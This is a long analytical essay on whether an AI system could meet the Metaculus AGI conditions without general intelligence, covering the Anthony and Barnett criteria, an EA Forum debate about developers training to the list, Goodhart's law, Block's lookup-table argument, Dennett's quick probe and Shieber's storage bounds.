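# Can an AI system meet the conditions set for AGI without being generally intelligent?

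## The conditions and what they were meant to test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system able to do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, some people define AGI by performance on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems), others by a system's internal workings, its economic impact or "vibes". Vibes are too vague for people who forecast AGI, bet on it or announce it, so they tend to list conditions that a system must meet.

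One such list, on the forecasting site Metaculus, includes the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The AI system has to learn the game from the picture on the screen and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play. A person who does this shows some ability to learn an unfamiliar task, which is presumably why the game is on the list. But engineers who only wanted to meet this condition could build a program that plays this one game and is useless at everything else. The program would do what the text requires without showing the ability that the condition's author hoped to reveal. Such a narrow pass is harder because the list has three other conditions and requires one system to meet all four, though people disagree about how much harder.

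A system can meet a condition without being generally intelligent even when its developers act in good faith. Developers routinely fine-tune models, which means they train an existing model further on examples of a particular task. A model fine-tuned on thousands of practice exam problems will do well on the exam because of that training. Test questions or answers can also end up in a model's training data by accident, which is called contamination, because models learn from text on the web and people post benchmarks there. A system can also find a shortcut, a way to succeed on a test without the ability it was meant to measure. For instance, if the right answers on a multiple-choice test are slightly longer than the wrong ones, a system can score well by picking the longest answer.

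In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. It depends on who is taking the test. An examiner who watches someone park, merge and stop on a hill can infer that this person can drive, because people who can do those things have nearly always learned to drive. A machine may get the same score in a very different way, and the examiner then needs some other reason to believe that it can do the rest of what driving requires.

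Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model during a test that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar game-like environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which let the model carry forward notes that it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacted long conversations. If someone had made "90% on ARC-AGI-3" a condition for AGI, Astra would have met it only with the second harness, and that person might not have thought to specify which harness to use.

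### The Metaculus question on weakly general AI

Metaculus collects probability distributions over dates from its users and scores them once a question resolves, meaning that its conditions have been ruled met or not met. Forecasters' scores therefore depend on the conditions as written, whatever they think of the purpose of those conditions.

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), the question at the centre of this dispute, opened on Metaculus on 18 January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. The site lists its author only as Anthony. An older version was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* (Metaculus). The list of conditions was therefore first used to define AGI, and now defines a weakly general AI system.

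The older text opens by describing the goal of the whole field as a machine capable of the general-purpose reasoning and problem-solving that humans do. It contrasts this with the narrow systems that had already taken over image recognition, speech recognition and translation. Anthony was also unhappy with how widely expert opinion varied. In one survey he cited, half of the AI researchers gave "high level machine intelligence" an even chance of arriving by 2040, and a fifth put that even chance at 2100 or later. To narrow the range, he wanted a definition that "connects more closely with established benchmarks". Established benchmarks are easy to check, but they are also public, so developers can train on them and their questions can leak into training data.

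Anthony described all four conditions as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human".

The system must reliably pass a Turing test, in which a judge converses with it and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Anthony specified the type of test that would win the silver prize in the Loebner competition, a yearly contest for chat programs. To win that prize, a program had to pass for human in text conversation. A general conversation can touch on anything, so in principle it tests a wide range of abilities. But the condition does not define "reliably" or specify the length of the conversation or the skill of the judges, and a short chat with an incurious judge would test very few abilities.

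The system must also score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as a larger set called Winogrande. Each question gives a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun and two candidates for what it refers to, so guessing yields 50%. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Grammar alone can't determine the answer, so the designers hoped that a right answer would show some knowledge of how trophies and suitcases behave. Anthony accepted any comparable dataset on which people reach 90% or more.

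The third task is the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from around 2015 to 2020. The system must reach the 75th percentile of that year's students (a score of 600 in 2016) using only images of the exam pages, so it has to read diagrams and layout as well as calculate. The older text allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and also allowed training on other mathematics problems arguably distinct from the SAT.

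The last condition is that the system learn to play Montezuma's Revenge from visual input and the standard controls. It is allowed the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play, so a developer can't get around the limit by running the game faster. This is the only condition explicitly about learning. The Turing test and the Winograd questions measure only how well the finished system performs and don't restrict how it was developed.

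The system must also be "unified", a requirement that applies to the whole list and that much of the later argument depends on. Anthony explained this as integrated enough that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd question, or report its progress aloud and identify objects while it plays the video game. He wanted a single system applicable to many problems, which should "not simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" specialised to these tasks. He added that he didn't mean the requirement as an extra test of introspection.

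The unified clause excludes a system that routes each test to a different specialist program, but it doesn't restrict what a single system is trained on. A developer could train one network on conversations, pronoun puzzles, mathematics and one Atari game, with enough practice at explaining itself to satisfy the examples, and argue that the network met the condition. An opponent could reply that such a network isn't "applicable to many problems", but Anthony didn't specify how many problems that requires or how to test for it.

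A system can qualify by direct demonstration, or on a confident and credible statement from its developers that an existing system can meet the conditions. If people contest the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he picks "in good faith" decide by majority vote. The list's purpose can therefore affect the result only if someone contests it, and only through how these three people read a loosely worded clause. The resolution date is the day the qualifying system and its capabilities first became public, which may be well before the vote.

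Anthony knew he could have set stricter conditions. The older text describes the list as setting "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a separate question about parity between human and machine intelligence, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), which he opened on 1 December 2016. In November 2025, forecasters gave parity before 2040 a 96% chance. *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a play-money market on Manifold with an earlier deadline, describes the same test. Three expert interviewers spend two hours putting an identical series of exam questions to a machine and three humans, who are graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science from top-25 research universities. Everyone has full internet access. The interviewers choose the questions and design them to favour the humans.

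The parity test is a higher bar than the weakly general list, partly because its questions are harder and partly because developers don't know what the interviewers will ask. For the weakly general list, they know in advance which game the system will be tested on and how many rooms it has.

### Barnett's stronger list

In August 2020 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, opened a second Metaculus question with harder tasks. A mirror of it, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, preserves an older wording in full. The system must do all of the following:

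- Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which both sides can send text, images and audio files. Adversarial means that the organisers instruct the judges to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants and unmask the machine. One successful demonstration is enough, as long as the Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robotic hardware and human-readable instructions. It must work autonomously, and again a single demonstration will do.
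- Answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, in a large multiple-choice dataset by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, commonly known as MMLU.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues, with a single attempt at each. A developer can't generate many programs and submit the best.

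Barnett kept the "unified" clause almost word for word but replaced the video game with the model car. In his version, the system might explain its reasoning on a quiz question or report its progress while assembling the car.

The wording has changed over time. Barnett's question opened in 2020 but refers to a "circa-2021" kit, so at least part of the text is a later revision. By 15 March 2026, the date of the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the condition no longer required at least 75% in every subject, only a 90% average. The 75% minimum had tested breadth directly. MMLU has 57 subjects, and its questions have four answer options, so guessing gives 25%. A system that scored 98% in fifty subjects and 33% in the other seven would average 90% and pass, but it would have failed under the older wording.

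Barnett also set out three ways for the question to resolve, whichever comes first: a direct demonstration of every condition, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of a special committee made up of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses. The committee can resolve the question without a demonstration, whereas the vote on the weakly general question is a way to settle disputes.

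Much of the extra difficulty comes from the adversarial judges and the robot. The judges matter more for ruling out a narrow system, because they can change the subject. Two hours of questions from people trying to expose a machine should exhaust its rehearsed small talk. The car kit is a physical version of an item on the weaker list. It is one named object that a laboratory could practise on for a year, so it is a less demanding test of general dexterity than it looks.

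### Necessary, sufficient or merely suggestive

Much confusion about these lists comes from not distinguishing three roles a condition can play. A condition is necessary if every AGI must meet it, so a system that fails it is not AGI. It is sufficient if any system that meets it must be AGI, so a narrow system cannot meet it. It is an indicator if meeting it raises the probability that a system is AGI, but neither meeting it nor failing it is conclusive.

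A little probability makes the difference precise. Write *G* for "the system is generally intelligent" and *C* for "the system meets the condition". If *C* is necessary, then P(*C* | *G*) = 1. If *C* is sufficient, then P(*C* | not *G*) = 0. For an indicator we need only that P(*C* | *G*) is larger than P(*C* | not *G*), and the strength of the evidence is the ratio between them:

odds of *G* after a pass = odds of *G* before × P(*C* | *G*) / P(*C* | not *G*)

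Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new system has a 10% chance of being general, that a general system would pass the test 90% of the time, and that a narrow one would pass 30% of the time. The ratio of the pass rates is 3, and a pass raises the probability that the system is general from 10% to 25%. Now suppose that developers have started to train for the test, and narrow systems pass 80% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.125, and a pass raises the probability from 10% to only about 11%. The same pass is now almost no evidence of generality, even though nobody has cheated. Disputes over narrow passes are largely about how high P(*C* | not *G*), the probability that a narrow system passes, is and whether requiring several varied conditions at once keeps it low.

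Both Metaculus questions define AGI by their lists, so that meeting every condition is both necessary and sufficient. Anthony wrote that "for these purposes" he would define an artificial general intelligence as a unified system that satisfies the criteria, and Barnett used the same construction. This is fine for scoring forecasts, and arguably unavoidable, because a question needs criteria to resolve. But stipulating a definition can't make a system generally intelligent in the ordinary sense. A reader who takes a Metaculus date as the date of AGI in that sense also needs an argument that meeting the list is sufficient for it. The change of title to "weakly general" partly acknowledges this.

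The conditions may not be necessary for general intelligence, especially those on Barnett's stronger list. The rough case for Anthony's conditions is that if a typical graduate can meet them easily, a system with the full range of human mental ability should too. But one of them is a 75th percentile score, which three quarters of that year's students didn't beat. Barnett required only that his tasks be "completable by at least some humans". Hardly anyone could average 90% across 57 subjects that include law, medicine and physics, but we don't conclude that everyone else, or anyone who can't use their hands, lacks general intelligence. A system could have every human mental ability and still leave Barnett's question unresolved because no robot had assembled the Ferrari.

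A narrow system is more likely to meet Anthony's conditions than Barnett's, mostly because of the judges in Barnett's list. But Barnett's question may also resolve years after the arrival of a system that most people would call AGI.

### Where the forecasts stand

Neither question had resolved by October 2026. That month, the median forecast on Metaculus, the date by which forecasters collectively see an even chance of the question resolving, was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for Barnett's question. About 1,800 people had forecast the first and 1,900 the second. Since 20 June, the medians had moved earlier by roughly ten and twenty-seven months, respectively.

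| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI (median) | General AI, Barnett's question (median) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

The median forecast date for weakly general AI moved eight months later between October 2025 and June 2026, then ten months earlier, ending about six weeks before where it started. A single reading therefore deserves less weight than people tend to give it.

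The middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI, around the October median, ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, so its lower end had already passed. A past date can make sense under the backdating rule. About a quarter of the probability was on a qualifying system already being public, with only the demonstration or the ruling missing, though some of it may come from old forecasts that nobody has updated.

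Forecasts for a single condition hint at which parts of the stronger list people find hard. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of 10 May 2029, four years before the median for Barnett's full list at the time. If forecasters were consistent, they expected another condition to take longer than the Turing test, and the model car is the obvious candidate. But only 175 people had answered the Turing test question, and the two forecasts may come from different groups of people.

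Other forecasts start from these dates. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the time between the creation of "a (weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Anyone who adds that figure to the forecast date for weakly general AI assumes that the earlier event will be a real step towards the later one. If a system met the conditions without being generally intelligent, they would be counting from the wrong date.

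A few people have bet on whether a system could meet the conditions without being generally intelligent. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve when Barnett's question does, and its creator will then decide whether the system responsible is general enough to call AGI. The creator worries that a rigid model, unable to create truly novel capabilities for itself, might still meet the conditions. In April 2026 the market stood at 76% for "too weak". I wouldn't rely on that number, because the market is tiny, uses play money and depends on one person's judgement, but the doubt is about the harder of the two lists.

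## The case that a list of conditions can be met by a system built for the list

Two people on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, argued in January 2026 over whether a developer could meet the Metaculus lists just by training for them. On 5 January, Greg Colbourn (2026) cited an aggregate of forecasts in *AI Risk timelines* that gave AGI about a 10% chance of arriving that year, and called for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI. The next day, a commenter with the username fergusq replied that the forecasts were about something else, because a system could show every indicator listed in the Metaculus questions without being general or dangerous.

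Apart from the Turing test, each condition on Anthony's list is a single task, and success at it doesn't show that a system would be good at any other. Training a model for a few known tasks is also much easier than building an AGI, so a system built for the list will come years earlier. For these reasons, fergusq concluded that if someone announces a system that meets the list, it is probably not an AGI. Barnett's list is stronger, but fergusq also found it insufficient, because a system can assemble a model car, solve programming problems and answer multiple-choice questions without generalising beyond those tasks.

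In fergusq's reading, the unified clause doesn't rule out the easy route, because a single neural network can take it. Training adjusts the network's weights, a large set of numbers, and the same weights can handle pronoun puzzles, algebra and a video game, whereas an ensemble of specialist models has separable parts. The distinction is less clear in practice, since many large models use only some blocks of their weights for each piece of text. But those blocks form during training and aren't separate modules for the SAT and Atari, so such a model would probably still count as unified.

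### The recipe, condition by condition

In the thread, fergusq outlines an example in which a developer takes an existing large language model (a network trained to continue text), such as OpenAI's GPT-5, and fine-tunes it for the tasks on the list. The outline omits the details, but they are easy to fill in.

The pronoun questions are the simplest case. Winogrande has about 44,000 of them, most of them released for training. A developer can fine-tune a model on those and stop when its score on unseen questions passes 90%. Anthony set no limit on this kind of training.

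For the SAT, the older wording on Metaculus limits only practice on real exams. A developer could commission a hundred thousand other problems of the same difficulty, lay them out like SAT pages and train on the images. Respecting the limit on real exams might be harder because, as fergusq pointed out, a model trained on vast amounts of data has very likely seen most of the exams from 2015 to 2020, and outsiders can't easily check.

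As fergusq noticed, the 100-hour limit on learning Montezuma's Revenge doesn't cover practice on very similar games. A developer could build hundreds of imitations with the same ladders, ropes, keys and skulls in different rooms, train a model on them for as long as the budget lasts, and start counting the 100 hours only when the model first sees the original. The model would then only have to learn the layout of 24 rooms in that time. A defender of the condition could correctly reply that people also arrive with practice, since anyone who picks up the joystick already knows that keys open doors. But people didn't get that knowledge from games designed to resemble this one, and they can use it in many other situations.

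The system must also be able to explain its answers and report its progress. The developer can add training examples that pair each solved problem, or each stretch of play, with a suitable sentence, such as "I'm going down the ladder to get the key". The model learns to produce similar sentences, whether or not they describe the computation that chose the move. Anthony's remark about introspection gives judges little ground for failing a system whose explanations are plausible but false, though it isn't quite the explicit permission for invented reasons that fergusq took it to be. fergusq also found it odd to leave out introspection, because a system that can't tell which tasks it is bad at can't set out to learn them.

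The recipe leaves out the Turing test, which is the hard part. fergusq conceded that the test isn't a narrow task and that an ideal adversarial version would be very difficult. But real tests are seldom ideal, and the result depends heavily on who the judges and human participants are and how much they know about the system and each other. A developer could prepare for a lenient panel by fine-tuning the model on chat logs until it was good at small talk, typing errors and changing the subject, but no step in the recipe would obviously work for a strict panel.

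Starting from GPT-5 also makes this an imperfect example of a narrow pass, because GPT-5 can already do many things that aren't on the list. fergusq thought fine-tuning on one task would "probably" make it worse at dissimilar ones. The example does show that fine-tuning alone can produce a pass. Any breadth the finished system had would predate the fine-tuning, and an observer would learn nothing new about that breadth from the pass. A purer version would train a new network on only the four tasks, but nobody knows how to produce convincing conversation without training on a very wide range of text.

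### The replies in the thread

Colbourn answered that the point of demanding four disparate tasks from one unified system was to exclude a system trained only for those tasks, and that anything that passed "would implicitly be general enough to do many other tasks". That seems to be what Anthony wanted, but Anthony's text doesn't rule out such training. Colbourn accepted this when fergusq pressed the point with the GPT-5 example.

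A panel ruling on a disputed claim might still read the clause as Colbourn first did. Forecasters can't know that in advance, and they may be forecasting different things. fergusq went too far in concluding that, if they are, nobody can use the combined forecast in an argument. Suppose half of the forecasters take the conditions literally and expect a pass around 2027, while the other half are waiting for real generality and expect it around 2035. The combined median will fall between those dates, at a time neither half expects. That median would be a poor estimate of when AGI will arrive, but the full distribution would still give some information about both events.

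Colbourn also objected that no one seemed to be building such a system, even though it already looked possible. This counts against fergusq's remark that it wouldn't be surprising if a laboratory built one just to gain media attention. Both lists had been public for more than five years by then. Either the system is harder to build than it sounds, most likely because of the Turing test, or no laboratory thought the attention was worth the effort. But Colbourn conceded the main claim by saying that the system looked possible. If a developer could build it, then meeting the list isn't sufficient for AGI, even if nobody has done so. The objection bears only on how likely it is that a system built for the list will meet it, and the lack of attempts up to January 2026 is weak evidence of what would happen in a year when someone has a reason to try.

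The thread also touched on the purpose of the forecasts. Colbourn feared AGI because it could automate AI research and quickly lead to superintelligence, and said the indicators were about human-level performance at nearly every kind of work, including AI research. Neither list includes an AI research task. The closest item is the set of interview-level programming problems on Barnett's list. fergusq suggested forecasting automated research directly, with significant and quantifiable breakthroughs as the criterion, then used another Metaculus question to show how badly this approach can fail.

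### A condition that a standard script can meet

The question resolves when an AI system exists that could, on request, build a general-purpose programming system. The programming system must be able to write, "from scratch", a deep-learning system that transcribes human speech.

The transcriber is the easy part to build. A programmer downloads the leading speech datasets from Hugging Face (a site for sharing models and data), picks a standard architecture, and runs a standard training script of under a hundred lines. The network starts with random weights, so in one ordinary sense the transcriber is already built "from scratch". According to fergusq, any modern coding model can write the script. To add the other layer, the first system trains a coding model in much the same way, on standard collections of text and code, and that model can then write the script. This takes an enormous amount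 of computing power, but that doesn't matter because the condition requires only that a system could comply.

According to the question's background section, the condition matters because a system that can design systems that design other systems could presumably design a better version of itself, and each version might then improve the next. The steps above produce only a mediocre transcriber with a familiar architecture, which is far from self-improvement. Building something to a known specification is a different ability from finding a better one, and a coding model can easily write new architectures that run but perform badly. If "from scratch" meant that the AI had to invent the architecture, the condition would serve its purpose much better, and fergusq suspected that some forecasters read it that way.

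The forecast supports that suspicion. Some commenters on Metaculus argued that existing systems already met the condition. Yet Metaculus' list *Forecasting AI Futures* shows an estimate of 24 April 2028 for what is apparently the same question, titled "When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?" Many forecasters were evidently waiting for something harder than the text requires, or doubted that Metaculus would accept a system that met only the text.

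### Block's table of conversations

More careful wording could fix some of these conditions, but there is also an argument against relying on behavioural tests at all. The philosopher Ned Block gave the first thorough version of it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), developing an idea that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised in 1956.

In principle, a machine could pass a one-hour Turing test by looking up its replies in a table. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though astronomically large. Programmers would go through all of them and store those in which the machine's side sounds like a sensible person. When the judge types an opening line, the machine would find a stored conversation that begins with that line and print the reply that comes next. When the judge responds, it would find a stored conversation that begins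 with all three lines and print the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would never work anything out, because the programmers would have done all the thinking beforehand.

The machine passes the test, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence. He used this example to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. If he is right, two systems could behave identically in every situation, including situations that never arise, even though only one of them is intelligent.

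If Block is right, passing a conversation test of fixed length can't be logically sufficient for intelligence, because an unintelligent system always has some chance of passing. That chance might be too small to matter, since nobody could store such a table, and defenders of the Turing test have made this reply. A judge could ask the machine about contract law or knitting and get a sensible answer, because the table covers every question that fits into the hour, so the machine isn't narrow in the way a fine-tuned model might be. Someone who cares about what an AI system can do, rather than whether it thinks, might reasonably call the machine general during that hour, though it would be useless afterwards.

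*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a critique of *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that is correct, a better behavioural test might reveal the lack of intelligence without anyone having to look inside the machine.

A tiny version of the table is easy to build for a video game. Montezuma's Revenge has no randomness of its own when it runs in an emulator, so a recorded list of joystick moves that once reached all 24 rooms will reach them again, unless the testers add some randomness. Anthony's condition excludes this trick because it requires the system to play from visual input, which the recording doesn't use.

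### Goodhart's law

Developers who know the conditions have much less to prepare for than Block's programmers, who had to prepare for every possible conversation. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

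Regressional Goodhart needs no bad intent. A score reflects the ability people care about plus other things, so anyone who picks the highest score also picks for the other things. In a Turing test, the number of judges a system fools depends on its understanding, but also on a likeable persona and on which judges it happens to get. Write the score as *X* = *V* + *N*, where *V* is understanding and *N* is everything else. If the two are independent and both follow bell curves around zero, then

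expected *V* when *X* = *x* is *x* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*N*))

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. If *V* and *N* vary equally, a system's expected understanding is only half as far above average as its score. A developer who tries fifty versions and submits the one that fooled the most judges will probably have picked a system that was partly lucky. A second test with new judges would remove some of the luck, but the persona would work on them as well.

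Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relation that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. The 90% average that Barnett requires on MMLU, the multiple-choice dataset, is an extreme case. People who know more about law, medicine and physics may well be better at learning new things too, but there is almost no evidence about what else a person with that average can do. A language model reaches it by training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the pattern among people is a poor guide to the model's other abilities.

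In causal Goodhart, someone raises a measure without going through what usually causes it to rise. People get Winograd questions right because they know how trophies and suitcases behave, but getting the answers right doesn't produce that knowledge. If a developer raises a model's score by training it on which words tend to appear together, the model may understand trophies and suitcases no better than before.

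Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who knows the measure and has their own aims. The imitation games are an example. The developer wants credit for a pass, studies the 100-hour limit and moves the practice to where the limit doesn't apply. This variant gives little warning, because the condition can look sound until someone decides to exploit it.

### Who gains from a pass

Developers have the clearest motive to meet the conditions, since a claim to have built AGI would attract customers, investors and press coverage. The Metaculus procedure also gives them unusual influence, because their own statement can be enough to resolve Anthony's question. That provision was still in place in March 2023, when Our World in Data (2023) reproduced the text. Until somebody objects, the evidence of success comes mainly from the developers themselves. They may also have several results to choose from,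 as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses, and an obvious reason to quote the highest.

Forecasters who predicted an early date also score better if Metaculus accepts a weak claim, while those who predicted a late one have a reason to contest it. Campaigners for a halt to AI development could cite a resolved AGI question as evidence of urgency. But rival laboratories and sceptics gain from exposing a weak claim, which makes announcing one riskier.

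Meeting a list of conditions attracts more attention when the list is presented as a definition of AGI. Few people would notice a model that solved school algebra and played a 1984 video game, but many would notice one that had met a well-known definition of AGI. Changing the question's title to "weakly general AI" probably reduced the attention a developer could expect, which might help to explain why nobody has openly pursued it.

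A published condition becomes less useful as a test even if no one is chasing a prize. A commenter in another EA Forum discussion, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, recounts an August 2024 talk by François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Chollet reportedly said that when a type of mistake becomes widely known, companies fine-tune their models to avoid it, but a slightly different prompt can still produce it. The companies may only be fixing a fault that users complained about, but anyone who then tries the famous example will get the impression that the model's reasoning has improved in general.

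For the same reason, meeting Anthony's conditions would have been better evidence of general ability in February 2020, a month after he published them, than it is now. The evidence would have been better still if the system's developers had finished training it before the list appeared.

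## The case that meeting varied conditions together shows general ability

Colbourn's first reply in the EA Forum thread was that a system able to pass such different tests would have to be good at much else. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, relied on the same idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed the Turing test as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. The interrogator communicates only by typing, which excludes qualities Turing thought irrelevant, such as beauty or speed on foot, but the questions and answers can cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". Within a few lines, his sample interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame.

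The interrogator can also ask follow-up questions, which isn't possible in a written exam like the SAT. Turing compared the game to an oral exam, in which an examiner finds out whether a student understands something or has only learnt it by heart. In his example, the witness has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Someone who had only memorised the sonnet would have no prepared answer to that question, because the interrogator thought of it only after hearing the previous reply.

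Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that programs at the end of the century came nowhere near this, and that fairly unsubtle questioning exposed the entrants in the previous decade's Loebner competitions. Programmers had built these entrants for the test, so their failure is some evidence that open questions can prevent even a system built for the test from passing it.

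### Dennett's great cities

In *Can Machines Think?* (2004), a chapter first published in 1985, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the assumption behind Turing's test the quick-probe assumption. It holds that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. If so, a short test can indicate a wide range of abilities that it doesn't check directly.

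His illustration was a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat quenelles, a French fish dish, for lunch. These things are signs of greatness rather than what it consists of. A city that offers all of them almost certainly has good bookshops, hospitals and universities too, because it takes a large, rich and varied population to support them. The combination is odd enough that few places would have all of these things for any other reason.

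Dennett admitted that a town could cheat on his test. The chamber of commerce of Great Falls, Montana, could hire some musicians, a few basketball players and a chef, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. He couldn't imagine why it would want to, and he saw no reason to give up a convenient test over such a remote possibility. Colbourn similarly objected that nobody seemed to be building a system to meet the conditions on the Metaculus list. But an AI developer has an obvious reason to want the title of AGI and, like the chamber of commerce, knows exactly which conditions it has to meet.

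In a Turing test, the judge chooses the questions during the test. Dennett borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd to show how much knowledge a single question can require. In the example, a committee denied a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence, and a reader needs to know something about committees, protesters and the purpose of permits to tell who "they" are. A judge can then ask what the group might do next, but a fixed dataset like Winogrande doesn't allow follow-up questions.

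Dennett was so confident in the unrestricted version that he wrote, "I defy anyone to improve upon it."

### How long a memorised conversation can last

Block's table machine, which looks up every reply in a store of prepared conversations, would be a direct counterexample to the quick-probe assumption if someone could build it. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Turing's remarks in a 1952 radio broadcast suggest a reply, which is that practical limits on storage rule out such a machine. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that the machine is logically possible and works out how long a test it could pass in the physical universe.

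English is quite predictable, so each character of text carries only about one bit of information, the equivalent of one choice between two options. There are therefore roughly 2^*n* different stretches of English that are *n* characters long. A table that covers any fixed share of them needs storage that also grows as 2^*n*, which means that every additional character doubles its size. Turned around, a table with *S* bits of storage can cover conversations of about

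*n* = log₂ *S* characters.

For *S*, Shieber used an estimate of how much information the universe could store. He assumed one bit in every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale below which physicists think storing information would create a black hole. That gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The accessible universe has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. The base-2 logarithm of that is about 670, so a table as large as the universe would run out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech.

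The estimate is very rough, but even a large error would hardly change the answer. If the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table could cover a conversation of 800 words, which is still less than five minutes of talk. Block had suggested that if matter is infinitely divisible, the table might fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber answers that physicists' limits on the information in any region apply however finely matter divides, and that these limits lower the total the universe could store to about 10¹²⁰ bits.

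In the calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber put the original estimate at 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times older would add about half a second. When he included the time needed to fetch a reply from a distant part of the table at the speed of light, the limit fell to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic terabit of storage per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

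These numbers rule out a table that covers most possible conversations, but a judge hears only one conversation, and a small table could contain that one by luck. To close this gap, Shieber borrowed the interactive proof from computer science. In such a proof, one party convinces another of a claim by answering questions that the questioner chooses at random and keeps secret until asking them. In one of his examples, a bluffer has an even chance of passing each round, so the chance of passing ten rounds is about one in a thousand.

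Applied to conversation, this works like an opinion poll. Suppose a system can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning. If a judge tries *k* of them at random, the probability that the system handles more than three quarters is below

e^(−*k*/16).

This chance is about 1 in 500 for 100 lines of questioning and about 1 in 270,000 for 200. A judge who sees a system succeed can therefore conclude that it would also have handled most of the questions nobody asked. This is Dennett's quick probe with a known chance of error.

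The questions have to be a fair sample, though. Shieber warns of the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well. The transcript looks impressive to outsiders but gives no evidence of how the program handles other topics. Developers can learn most of the topics in advance from the Metaculus list. A table of answers to every pronoun question in a public dataset would fit on a phone, so Shieber's storage bound doesn't rule out such a table unless the testers write new questions.

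Shieber also claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether another argument defeats the Turing test. His bound excludes machines that recite stored replies. Present language models clearly don't hold conversations that way, because a two-terabyte model used purely as a lookup table would cover only about 44 characters of conversation, or nine words. A model that talks sensibly for an hour must be working out many of its replies from patterns that apply to more than one conversation. But fergusq's fine-tuned GPT-5 would do the same, and its patterns might apply to SAT-style problems and little else, so the bound can't distinguish it from a general system.

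### Four passes as evidence

The Metaculus list includes only one open conversation, so the case for the whole list depends on what several passes show together. Among people, scores on very different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, though *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to that literature. The argument from evidence doesn't need such a correlation, but it does need narrow systems to be unlikely to pass every condition. If they are, several fairly weak tests can together provide strong evidence, which is the best argument for a varied list. In the earlier invented example, a system had a 10% chance of being general, or odds of 1 to 9, and one pass tripled those odds because general systems passed 90% of the time and narrow ones 30%. If there are four such conditions and the passes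 are independent, so that passing one makes a narrow system no more likely to pass another, each pass triples the odds again. Four passes multiply the original odds by 81, which makes them 9 to 1, or a 90% probability that the system is general.

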